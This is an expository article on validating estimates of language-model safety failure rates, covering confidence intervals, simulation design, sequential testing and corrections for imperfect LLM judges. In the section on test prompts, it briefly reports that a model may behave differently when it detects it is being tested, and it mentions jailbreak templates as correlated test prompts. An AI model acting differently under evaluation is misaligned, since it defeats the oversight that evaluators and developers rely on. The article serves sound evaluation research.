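# Using synthetic and real prompt data to validate estimates of language model safety failure rates

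## What a failure rate is and what it takes to check an estimate of one

The safety failure rate of a language model is the probability that its response to a prompt breaks a stated safety criterion, such as a ban on instructions for building weapons. Developers and outside evaluators estimate this rate, usually before a release, to judge how much harm a model may do once people use it. They can't determine the rate by inspecting the model, so they send it a limited number of prompts, label the responses (often with a second language model) and calculate the percentage that fail. Each step can introduce error, so the estimation method itself needs to be checked. Researchers can test it on simulated data, for which they set the true rate, and on real prompts, which provide the conditions that matter but for which the true rate is seldom known.

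### Three targets

Two random draws lie behind every observation. A prompt P comes from a prompt distribution, meaning a population of prompts with their frequencies. The model then produces a response, and because it picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can bring a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Let S equal 1 if the response breaks the criterion and 0 if it does not. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, define the failure rate as the expectation of S:

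$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[S] = \Pr(S = 1)$$

The expectation runs over both draws, so a failure rate has no definite value until someone says which prompts it refers to.

When the prompt is fixed at a particular text p, only the response is random. The probability of failure is then q(p) = Pr(S = 1 | P = p), which Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call "query-risk" in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The failure rate is the average of q(p) over the prompt distribution, and models that behave very differently can have the same average. Suppose model A always fails on 3% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 3% of the time on every prompt. Both have a failure rate of 3%. But a user who sends any one prompt to model B 100 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, while repeating a prompt to model A never changes whether the answer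 is unsafe. Most safety evaluations, as Angell and colleagues observe, vary the prompts and sample only one or a few responses to each, which reveals little about q(p).

Very rare failures are a third target, because simple counting doesn't work for them. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will produce one such answer a day on average. A test with 400 prompts will almost surely find none. Even if the true rate is 0.75%, a 400-prompt test will find no failures about one time in twenty. Larger tests can detect rarer failures, but they will still miss some. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and so would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.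 Estimating rates that low requires other methods, such as importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from a distribution where failures are more common and then reweights the results to match the original distribution.

### Twelve flags in 400 prompts

An evaluator sends 400 prompts to a model and collects one response to each. A judge, which is a model or classifier that labels each response as a failure or not, flags 12 of them as failures. The estimated failure rate is 12/400, or 3%. This estimate can be wrong in three ways.

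Chance comes in with the sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For scores of 0 and 1 the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and its long-run average, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{400}} \approx 0.0085$$

or 0.85 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 1.3% to 4.7%. Miller splits the variance behind this figure into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the randomness of the responses. Ten responses per prompt instead of one would cut the second part to a tenth and leave the first as it was. For model B above, whose prompts are all alike, that is a large gain in precision. For model A it is no gain at all.

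An evaluator may want the failure rate on exactly these 400 prompts, or the rate over the wider population of prompts like them. The choice of prompts is a source of error only in the second case. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for tests of ability, between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the simple formula gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed test. The same applies to failure rates, because they and accuracy are both averages of zeros and ones.

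The judge is the next source of error. It has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation between these rates and the share of responses that the judge flags:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \theta$$

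Suppose a judge flags 12 of 400 responses, or 3%. If it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, the implied failure rate is 1.14%, and about 8 of the 12 flags are false alarms. If it catches only 60% of failures but never raises a false alarm, the implied failure rate is 5%. If it wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, a model that never failed would draw 12 flags on average. Small changes in this false positive rate matter most when failures are rare, because nearly all the responses are then safe ones that the judge could wrongly flag. Methods that try to correct for the judge's errors need human labels to estimate its error rates.

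Finally, the estimate depends on which prompts are in the test. Suppose that the evaluator wrote 200 of the 400 prompts to provoke failures, that the model fails on 6% of those and never on the rest, and that the judge is perfect. The test gives a failure rate of 3%. If 1 in 100 prompts from users is of the provoking kind, the failure rate in use is 0.06%, a fiftieth of the estimate. Williams and colleagues list several reasons to expect the two rates to differ: test suites can be too narrow to include the uses that cause failures, evaluators often pick prompts because they are likely to bring out failures, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The estimate can also be too low if users do things that no test writer thought of. More prompts from the same source would not correct the error in either case.

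### Describing the error of a method

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate. The rule so far has been to divide flags by prompts. A single estimate cannot show whether the rule is good, so statisticians ask how it would perform over many repetitions of the same experiment, each with 400 fresh prompts. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017), a tutorial from medical statistics, sets out the standard measures. We can illustrate them with the judge that has a 2% FPR, where the true failure rate is 1.14% and the estimates average 3%.

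Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth, here 1.86 percentage points. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, here 0.85 squared, or about 0.73. Mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the truth. It equals squared bias plus variance, here 3.47 + 0.73 = 4.20. Its square root, about 2 percentage points, is a fair measure of how far off the method typically is. With 40,000 prompts instead of 400, the variance would fall to less than 0.01, but the mean squared error would fall only to 3.48. Some estimators are designed with a small bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance, so researchers often compare methods by mean squared error.

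A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The proportion of experiments in which it actually does is called its coverage. In this example, coverage for the uncorrected flag rate is about 34%. At 4,000 prompts it is practically zero, because the intervals become narrower around the wrong number. Morris and colleagues explain that, in general, coverage gets worse as the sample grows if the bias stays constant.

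"Coverage" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. When Williams and colleagues write that evaluations have insufficient coverage, they mean that the prompts do not span the situations in which the model will be used. Prompt coverage and interval coverage do not guarantee each other. An evaluator with a perfect judge and a sound formula could have 95% interval coverage for the failure rate on English homework questions and still learn nothing about how often the model fails when running code, even if that is what people mostly use it for.

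### Why the method needs its own test

The textbook formula for a 95% interval can give misleading results even when the judge is perfect and the prompts come from exactly the right distribution. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the model will not fail once in about two out of three experiments with 400 prompts. The estimate and its standard error are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and excludes the true rate. The interval's coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, is therefore about one third instead of 95%. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, and 400 prompts are too few for an event this rare.

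An evaluator with one set of results cannot tell whether the interval contains the true rate, because the true rate is unknown. Mathematics can sometimes show how a method performs, but Morris and colleagues point out that such results may hold only if the data follow the assumed model. They recommend simulation when assumptions fail or the data are messy, and for catching mistakes in the code. To measure bias, mean squared error or interval coverage, a researcher has to repeat the estimate many times and compare each result with a reference value that stands in for the true one.

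### Where a reference value comes from

The most certain reference value is a parameter that the experimenter sets. The experimenter specifies a data-generating process, meaning an explicit random procedure, and a computer draws labels from it without using a language model. In one of their tests, Shen and colleagues set the failure rate at 50%, the judge's TPR at 90% and its FPR at 10%, and check how close each estimator comes to 50%. *Monte Carlo Integration in Simple and Complex Simulation Designs* (2024) recommends taking the true value directly from the parameters where possible. For example, if the process draws per-prompt failure probabilities from a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 9.7, their mean is 0.3/(0.3 + 9.7), which is exactly 3%.

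The experimenter thus knows the truth without error but has assumed everything else. The recipe determines whether the judge makes more mistakes on some topics than on others, whether similar prompts tend to fail together, and how common failures are. A rate of 50% is convenient for comparing estimators, but Shen and colleagues note that modern models typically have low failure rates, and a method that does well at 50% may do badly at 0.1%.

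Such data are often called "synthetic", but Williams and colleagues use that word for test prompts that did not come from users. Here "simulated data" means numbers or labels produced by a data-generating process, and "generated prompts" means inputs to a real language model that were produced by a formula, a template or another model. The true failure rate is known for simulated data because the researcher sets it, but not for generated prompts.

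A second way to check an estimate is to use a large dataset that people have already labelled. The researcher treats the dataset as the whole population, counts its failures to get the reference value, and then estimates that value as if only a small part of the human labels were available. Shen and colleagues do this 1,000 times with SafeRLHF, a collection of model responses with human safety labels. The judge is a real model whose errors may be uneven, which is a clear improvement on generating its errors from a recipe. The researcher still assumes that the human labels are right and that the dataset resembles something of wider interest. Morris and colleagues warn that results from resampling apply to an imaginary infinite population with exactly the features of that one dataset. If half the responses in the dataset are unsafe, for example, the method is again tested only at a failure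 rate of 50%.

A researcher can closely estimate the failure rate for a single prompt by sampling many responses. Angell and colleagues sample 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests and use the resulting frequencies to check a method that needs far fewer samples. The responses come from the model itself, so nobody has to invent a distribution for them. The reference value still has sampling error, which is largest relative to the estimate when failures are rare, the case of most interest. At a per-prompt failure probability of 1%, 10,000 responses yield about 100 failures and a standard error of a tenth of the estimate. At 0.01%, they yield one failure on average and none at all 37% of the time. An automated judge also labels the responses for both the reference value and the estimate being checked, so the comparison tests the sampling method but not the judge's accuracy.

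Failure rates that developers observe after release come closest to what an estimate is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, had a model write the next response to each, and compared its failure rate with the rate in real traffic once the model was in use. Unlike the other three designs, this one can reveal a mismatch between test prompts and actual use. But it does not separate the sources of error. A forecast may be wrong because the method is poor, users changed their habits, or the test environment differed from the real one. The real traffic studied also excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

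Williams and colleagues used the same automated grader for both the forecast and the outcome. They acknowledge that it may be imperfect, although earlier work had validated it. If such a grader missed half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast and outcome would agree perfectly, but both would be half the true rate.

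## Simulated data with a known failure rate

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true failure rate and can see immediately if an estimate is, for example, half the true value. How much an evaluator can learn about a method this way depends on the failure rates, sample sizes and kind of data the experimenter chose.

### From a fixed rate to a coverage figure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a formula for 95% intervals works for a test of 400 prompts when the failure rate is 3%. The simulation has five steps:

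1. Fix the true failure rate θ at 3% and the sample size at 400.
2. Draw 400 labels, each of which is 1 (unsafe) with probability 3% and otherwise 0 (safe). They stand for one complete evaluation with a perfect judge.
3. Apply the formula to the labels, without using θ, and store the estimate and the interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh labels until there are R intervals.
5. Count the intervals that contain 3% and divide by R.

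The result is the estimated coverage. The stored estimates also give the bias and mean squared error. Morris and colleagues advise researchers to settle the aims, the data-generating process, the quantity to estimate, the methods to compare and the performance measures before they write any code.

The count in step 5 has a sampling error of its own, called Monte Carlo error. Each interval either contains the true rate or misses it, so the count behaves like the number of failures in a safety test and has the same kind of standard error. For coverage c and R repeats it is

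$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{R}}$$

At 95% coverage, this error is 1.5 percentage points with 200 repeats and 0.2 points with 10,000. With 200 repeats, a sound method's measured coverage could easily be 92% or 98%. Researchers can also use the formula to choose R in advance. *A comparison of the statistical performance of different meta-analysis models*, a simulation study from medical statistics, needed 1,900 repeats for an error of half a point and used 2,000. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction*, the protocol for another medical simulation, specifies 1,500, which gives an error of about 0.6 points.

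Slow computation can force the number of repeats much lower. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) tests its intervals with only 15 to 30 repeats per setting, having cut the planned numbers twice to save running time. At 95% coverage, the Monte Carlo error is 5.6 points with 15 repeats and 4.0 with 30. A method with a true coverage of 90% would succeed in all 15 repeats about one time in five. The study reports bounds on its coverage figures, and the lower 95% bound for 15 successes out of 15 is 78%. Fifteen repeats can expose a method that fails half the time, but they can't distinguish 90% coverage from 95%.

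### A test in which nothing fails

With 100 prompts and a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of observing no failures is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%. The usual interval then has zero width, as in the earlier example with 400 prompts, and misses the true rate. With one to five failures, the interval contains the true rate. With six or more, it lies entirely above the true rate, but this happens in only 0.05% of samples. The interval therefore contains the true rate in 63.3% of samples, instead of the intended 95%.

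A simulation with 10,000 repeats would also give about 63%, give or take half a percentage point. The exact sum is better for a method this simple, and it is a good way to check simulation code before using that code on methods that have no exact answer.

More prompts don't solve the problem if failures are also rarer. With 10,000 prompts and a failure rate of 0.01%, the expected number of failures is again one, and the coverage is again 63%. The bootstrap doesn't solve it either. It draws many new datasets from the observed one, with replacement, and uses the spread of their estimates as the interval. If all 100 observed responses are safe, every new dataset will also contain only safe responses. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which compares interval methods by simulation, addresses this weakness with pseudo-counts, artificial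 observations that keep the estimated proportion away from 0 and 1.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the collapse by calculating the standard error differently. The usual formula uses the standard error implied by the estimate. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates and keeps each θ that is close enough to the estimate, judged by the standard error that θ itself implies:

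$$|\hat{\theta} - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Solving this for θ gives the two ends of the interval. When no failures appear, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), which is 3.7% for 100 prompts. The evaluator then reports a failure rate between 0% and 3.7%, which includes the true rate of 1%.

Wilson's coverage in this example is 92.1%, a little short of 95%. The interval misses when a sample contains three or more failures, because its lower end is then just above 1%. These misses overstate the failure rate, whereas nearly all the misses of the usual interval imply that the model never fails. A safety evaluator should care much more about the second kind. Coverage alone doesn't distinguish the two, so the misses on each side are worth counting separately. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) does this in a simulation with 2,000 repeats for each of five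 conditions and sample sizes from 8 to 64, and also records how often a sample contains only zeros.

### Intervals for small tests

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares these methods in a large simulation. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual normal-approximation interval when samples are large. The paper focuses on tests of fewer than a few hundred items, which are increasingly common because good expert-written questions are expensive. The simulation scores answers as right or wrong, but the single-model intervals treat the two symmetrically, so an accuracy of 95% is equivalent to a failure rate of 5%.

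In the basic experiment they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy they generated 200 datasets of 3 items, 200 of 10, 200 of 30 and 200 of 100, which makes 80,000 datasets in all. They then calculated five kinds of interval:

- the normal approximation;
- the bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples;
- the Wilson interval;
- the Clopper-Pearson interval, which keeps every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject and so guarantees at least the stated coverage;
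- a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior distribution over the true rate, updates it with the data and takes the central 95% of the result.

The uniform prior treated all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n responses, the updated distribution was a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k.

Repeating the whole experiment five times with different random seeds gave standard errors in coverage of about 0.1 points or less. The repeats were useful because datasets that share a true rate are not independent evidence about average coverage across rates, so the simple Monte Carlo formula could have understated the standard errors.

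With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The normal and bootstrap intervals both did worse on smaller datasets, and both were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Coverage for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every dataset size. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true value often enough but was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single model.

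They went on to test grouped questions, such as several questions about one reading passage. Each passage t has its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution centred on the overall accuracy θ:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta))$$

Passages are all about equally hard when d is large, but when d is small the model tends to get nearly everything right on some passages and nearly everything wrong on others. Miller proposed a standard error that allows for this correlation between answers on the same passage, but its intervals still had too little coverage in small datasets. Only a Bayesian interval based on the grouped model had the right coverage at all dataset sizes.

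Two further experiments each compared two models. When each model answered its own set of questions, the normal interval for the difference in accuracy had far too little coverage in small samples, while Fisher's exact test, which gives an interval for the odds ratio, had too much coverage. In the other experiment, both models answered the same questions, as when a developer runs the same prompts before and after a safety fix. The simulation made the two models' results correlated, usually positively, since a hard question tends to be hard for both. All the non-Bayesian methods had much too little coverage in small samples in this experiment.

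Bowyer and colleagues also applied the intervals to real results from a 20-question test of tool use. Some of the normal intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Real data can reveal such impossible intervals, but it can't be used to measure coverage because the true rate is unknown.

The simulated comparison favours the Bayesian method because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval uses as its prior. When the true rates come from the prior, the updated distribution correctly describes the rates behind, for example, all simulated datasets of 100 items with exactly 3 failures, so a 95% interval contains 95% of those rates. The same is true for every other number of failures, so the average coverage has to be 95% at any sample size. The simulation could have exposed a programming error or a poor numerical approximation,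 but it could not have shown that the method works when the prior is wrong. The experiments with grouped and paired questions also used the same distributions to generate and analyse the data.

Bowyer and colleagues chose a uniform prior so that the data, rather than a strong prior belief, would determine the interval. To address the objection, they also repeated the experiments with true accuracies drawn from three other distributions, centred on 17%, 50% and 83%, while keeping the uniform prior for the Bayesian interval. In the basic experiment, the mismatch between the prior and the true distribution made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly with more data. The results were much the same when they fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and generated 3,000 datasets for each value. Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal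 approximation, and often better.

This is a good answer for the tested rates. But the fixed accuracies go up to only 95%, a failure rate of 5%, and many safety failures are much rarer. In the fixed-accuracy check for grouped questions, the parameter d still came from the distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so that check removed only part of the circularity.

### Intervals that allow early stopping

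Bowyer and colleagues fixed the number of items in advance. When human labels are expensive, an evaluator may prefer to check the interval as labels come in and stop when it is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals don't account for this stopping rule. Suppose the true failure rate is 3%, and the evaluator first checks after 20 prompts and plans to stop once the normal-approximation interval is less than 5 points wide. In 54% of evaluations, the first 20 prompts will produce no failures, so the interval will have zero width and the evaluator will stop and report a failure rate of 0%.

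*CELEUS* (2026) presents intervals meant to be valid whenever the evaluator stops. The method starts with a fixed pool of N items and a cheap prediction s of the target model's error on each, for which a smaller model can be used. At round t it selects an unlabelled item i with a known probability q and obtains the true error ℓ. The signal from that round is

$$\hat{S}_t = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{labelled before } t} \ell_j + \sum_{\text{not yet labelled}} s_j\Big) + \frac{\ell_i - s_i}{Nq}$$

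The bracket fills in the missing labels with predictions, and the last term corrects for the error in those predictions. Dividing by q adjusts for the method selecting some items more often than others. On average the signal equals the pool's true error rate even if the predictions are poor, and better predictions only reduce the signal's variance.

The interval comes from an imaginary series of bets. For each candidate error rate v, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the signals will average something other than v. If v is the pool's true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The interval consists of all candidates for which the stake has stayed below 40. The bound covers all rounds at once, so the evaluator can check the interval as often as they like. The 1 in 40 chance uses half of the 5% error allowance. The other half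 goes to a correction that widens the interval, because the pool is itself a sample from a larger population.

The simulated test compared this method with Cer-Eval, an earlier method that learns how to group items from those labelled so far. Each simulated item belonged to a hidden group with an error probability between 10% and 90%. Cer-Eval sorts items using a numerical representation of their text, which was unrelated to the hidden groups, so any pattern it found was due to chance in the labelled items. Each trial generated a new pool and stopped when the interval was 5 points wide. The test consisted of 50 runs of 1,000 trials each.

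Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value in 16.1% of trials, over three times the permitted 5%. The CELEUS intervals missed in 2.1%, and a simpler betting method without predictions missed in 3.0%. With 50,000 trials, the Monte Carlo error is at most about 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between Cer-Eval and the others. The choice of setting matters more than this error, because *CELEUS* describes the setting as a diagnostic case and Cer-Eval's mathematical guarantee covers only groups fixed in advance. Morris and colleagues consider it useful to test methods under extreme conditions to find out when they fail. The 16.1% miss rate shows that Cer-Eval can fail, but it doesn't estimate how often Cer-Eval would fail on ordinary tests.

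For the test on real data, *CELEUS* used three labelled collections: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews, 68,221 items), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions, 115,700) and AG News (news topics, 127,600). Six pairings of a small model with a larger target model, with 50 random seeds each, gave 300 runs per collection. The results at the stopping point were:

| Collection | CELEUS: intervals that missed | Simpler betting method: intervals that missed | Median labels needed, CELEUS / simpler method |
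|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3,156 / 6,889 |
| MMLU | 0.0% | 0.7% | 3,242 / 8,144 |
| AG News | 1.3% | 0.7% | 5,840 / 15,336 |

The method may still miss sometimes, even though it had no misses in 300 runs. *CELEUS* reports Wilson intervals for these figures, and the upper end for 0 out of 300 is 1.3%.

CELEUS's miss rate stays below the permitted 5% in both the simulated and real tests, but the two test slightly different things. Each simulated trial used a new pool, while the real test kept the pool and the model's answers fixed and changed only the selection of items between runs. The real test therefore checks whether an evaluator who labels part of MMLU can estimate the error rate on all of MMLU. It can't check estimates for a wider population of questions, because the error rate in that population is unknown. *CELEUS* attributes the low miss rates to two cautious features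 of the method, the allowance for stopping at any time and the correction for the wider population.

That correction would be a serious obstacle in most safety tests. It adds about half a point on each side of the interval for the three large collections, but would add 7.4 points on each side for a pool of 400 prompts. The method cuts the interval off at 0%, which removes some or all of the widening on the lower side when failures are rare. But with 400 prompts the upper end could never be below 7.4%, and a pool of fewer than about 880 could never yield an interval as narrow as 5 points. Even 5 points is wide for a rare failure. *CELEUS* includes one safety example, with 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and an automatic toxicity score between 0 and 1 for each response. The average score was 4.7%, so an interval 5 points wide was about as large as the average itself. The method needed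 a median of 529 evaluations, against 745.5 for the simpler betting method, but *CELEUS* chose one of the method's settings by trying five values on the same data, and it reports no miss rate for this test.

### What makes a simulation a fair test

A fair simulation has to include failure rates like those the evaluator expects to meet. The following table gives the exact coverage of four 95% intervals with 100 prompts and a perfect judge:

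| True failure rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 92.1% |
| 0.17% | 15.6% | 84.4% | 98.7% | 84.4% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend do well at a failure rate of 5% but become erratic at lower rates. At 0.17%, a single failure in the sample pushes the lower end of either interval above the true rate. At 0.01%, the Bayesian interval never contains the true rate. Even with no failures it starts at 0.025%, because the central 95% of the distribution always leaves out the lowest values. This miss does little harm in practice, since an evaluator who reports "at most 3.6%" is still correct. Bowyer and colleagues also tested another type of Bayesian interval, which takes the most probable values and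 would start at 0 when there are no failures.

Their main experiment could hardly have revealed any of this, because it averaged coverage over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only about one in a hundred of those rates is below 1%, so they barely affect the average. Bowyer and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval too conservative, which is reasonable for ordinary accuracy scores. For rare safety failures, it looks like the better choice because it is the only one of the four that guarantees its stated coverage at every rate.

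Independence between items can matter even more than the choice of interval. Suppose a test of 400 prompts consists of 40 jailbreak templates (wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards) with ten variants of each, and all ten variants of a template either fail or succeed together. The test then effectively has only 40 observations. If the true failure rate is 3%, a Wilson interval calculated as if all 400 prompts were independent contains the true rate 37% of the time, compared with 95% if they were independent. This is an extreme case, because real variants are unlikely to agree perfectly, but a simulation that draws every label independently would not reveal the problem.

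A simulation is circular if its data come from the same model that the estimator assumes. The problem is easy to miss because the results look good. Success shows that the mathematics and code are correct, but not how the estimator performs when the assumption is false. The same is true of simulations of judge errors and of the waiting time until a first unsafe response. Researchers can avoid circularity by generating the data under one model and analysing them under another, as Bowyer and colleagues did when they changed the distribution of true accuracies but kept the same prior.

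A related mistake, which Morris and colleagues list among the common pitfalls, is to treat information available only in the simulation as if the estimator could use it in practice. *CELEUS* includes a version of its method that selects items by their true prediction errors, but presents it only as an unattainable ideal. In another experiment, on a score with no natural maximum, it took the largest value in the whole labelled pool as the upper limit. An evaluator who has labelled only part of the pool couldn't do that, so *CELEUS* treats the result as an empirical comparison that doesn't verify the guarantee for the wider population.

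Varying one parameter at a time can also mislead, because the normal interval breaks down only when the expected number of failures (the sample size times the failure rate) is small. An experimenter who fixes the failure rate at 10% and increases the sample from 100 to 10,000 will see the interval improve steadily. One who fixes the sample at 10,000 and tries rates of 10% and 1% will see no problem. Morris and colleagues recommend trying all combinations of the parameters where possible. If that takes too long, they suggest predicting the result for an untested combination, running it, and investigating further if the prediction is wrong.

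The range of sample sizes in a simulation also needs to be chosen carefully. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that a Bayesian method for comparing two models on paired pass-or-fail scores performs worse beyond about 125 items. A simulation limited to 100 items would not have shown this. Arawjo also offers a software package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. Arawjo tests the whole package by simulation as well as its parts, because methods that work separately can fail when combined.

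Finally, experimenters can take their parameters from real data. Morris and colleagues found that, of 97 medical simulation studies that generated data from an explicit statistical model, only 27 fully based their parameter values on real data, and one did so in part. The most careful of these studies used 14,886 published meta-analyses. An evaluator could likewise estimate how failure rates vary between topics, or how strongly failures are correlated across variants of a prompt, and use those estimates in a simulation. The evaluator would still know the true rate exactly, and the rest of the set-up would be less arbitrary.

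But the real data must contain the information that the simulation needs. Suppose an evaluator has one response to each of 400 prompts and 12 of them are failures. These labels are consistent with a model that fails 3% of the time on every prompt, and also with one whose per-prompt failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 9.7, in which most prompts are nearly safe and a few are dangerous. With one response per prompt, the two models produce labels with exactly the same distribution, so adding more prompts would not distinguish them. If users repeat a randomly chosen prompt ten times, however, the chance of at least one unsafe response is 26% under the first model and 20% under the second. To choose between them, the evaluator would have to sample several responses to the same prompt.

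## Correcting for an imperfect judge: simulated labels and human-labelled data

The intervals in the previous section assume that every label is right. An evaluator often has thousands of labels from a judge that makes mistakes, and can pay people to check a few hundred. In the examples below, the judge alone has labelled n responses, and both the judge and people have labelled another m. The human labels count as the truth and show how often the judge is wrong. Several methods combine the two sets, and some handle rare failures much better than others.

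### Inverting the flag rate

As the first section explained, the judge flags a share FPR + (TPR − FPR)θ of all responses. This is the sum of the failures it catches, TPR × θ, and its false alarms, FPR × (1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and first served to correct the results of medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

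The evaluator takes the flag rate from the n responses and estimates TPR and FPR from the m human-labelled ones. The formula is undefined if TPR and FPR are equal, because the flags then provide no information about failures. If they are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the numerator.

An uncorrected flag rate can be right by accident. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when this happens for accuracy scores, and the same algebra holds for failure rates. False alarms exactly replace missed failures when

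$$\theta = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + 1 - \text{TPR}}$$

The flag rate overestimates the failure rate below this point and underestimates it above. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the point is a failure rate of 50%. If the FPR is 2% instead, it is about 17%. Safety failure rates are usually much lower than both values, so an uncorrected judge will normally overstate them.

The correction removes this bias at the cost of a larger variance, which for large samples is

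$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \theta\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m}\right]$$

where f is the flag rate. More judge labels shrink only the first term in the bracket. The second comes from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly, and only more human labels can reduce it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, estimates how much the judge overstates the failure rate on average, rather than estimating its two error rates. Suppose the judge flags 10.8% of 10,000 responses. Among 200 other responses, it flags 22 (11%), but people find only 2 failures (1%). The judge therefore overstates the failure rate by 10 percentage points, and subtracting this from 10.8% gives a PPI estimate of 0.8%.

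The same calculation can start from the human labels. People found 1%, and the judge flagged 0.2 points less in the large set than in the small one, so the estimate comes down by 0.2 points. PPI++, a refinement of the method, multiplies this adjustment by a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar f_n - \bar f_m)$$

Here h̄ is the failure rate in the small set according to human labels, and the two f̄ are the judge's flag rates in the large and small sets. With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. If the judge flags a larger share of the small set than of the large set, the small set probably contains too many failures, so the estimate should be lowered by an amount that depends on how closely flags follow failures. The best λ is therefore the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, reduced slightly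 because n is finite.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has a lower variance still, the lowest that any well-behaved method can achieve with such data. In their simulations, across a wide range of settings, an estimator equivalent to PPI++ in large samples beat ordinary PPI, and both had less bias and more efficient intervals than Rogan-Gladen.

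### Maximum likelihood, with and without limits on the judge

A third approach treats θ, TPR and FPR as three unknowns and looks for the values that make all the observed labels most probable. Let n₁₁ be the number of human-labelled responses that both people and the judge call failures, n₁₀ the failures that the judge missed, n₀₁ its false alarms, and n₀₀ the responses that both call safe. In the large set, the judge flags j₁ responses and passes j₀. The log-likelihood is then

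$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& j_1\log f + j_0\log(1-f)\\ &+ (n_{11}+n_{10})\log\theta + (n_{01}+n_{00})\log(1-\theta)\\ &+ n_{11}\log\text{TPR} + n_{10}\log(1-\text{TPR})\\ &+ n_{01}\log\text{FPR} + n_{00}\log(1-\text{FPR})\end{aligned}$$

with f again equal to FPR + (TPR − FPR)θ. Unconstrained maximum likelihood lets all three unknowns range from 0 to 1. In large samples it has the same variance as PPI++, so on its own it gains nothing. But TPR and FPR now appear explicitly, and the evaluator can restrict them.

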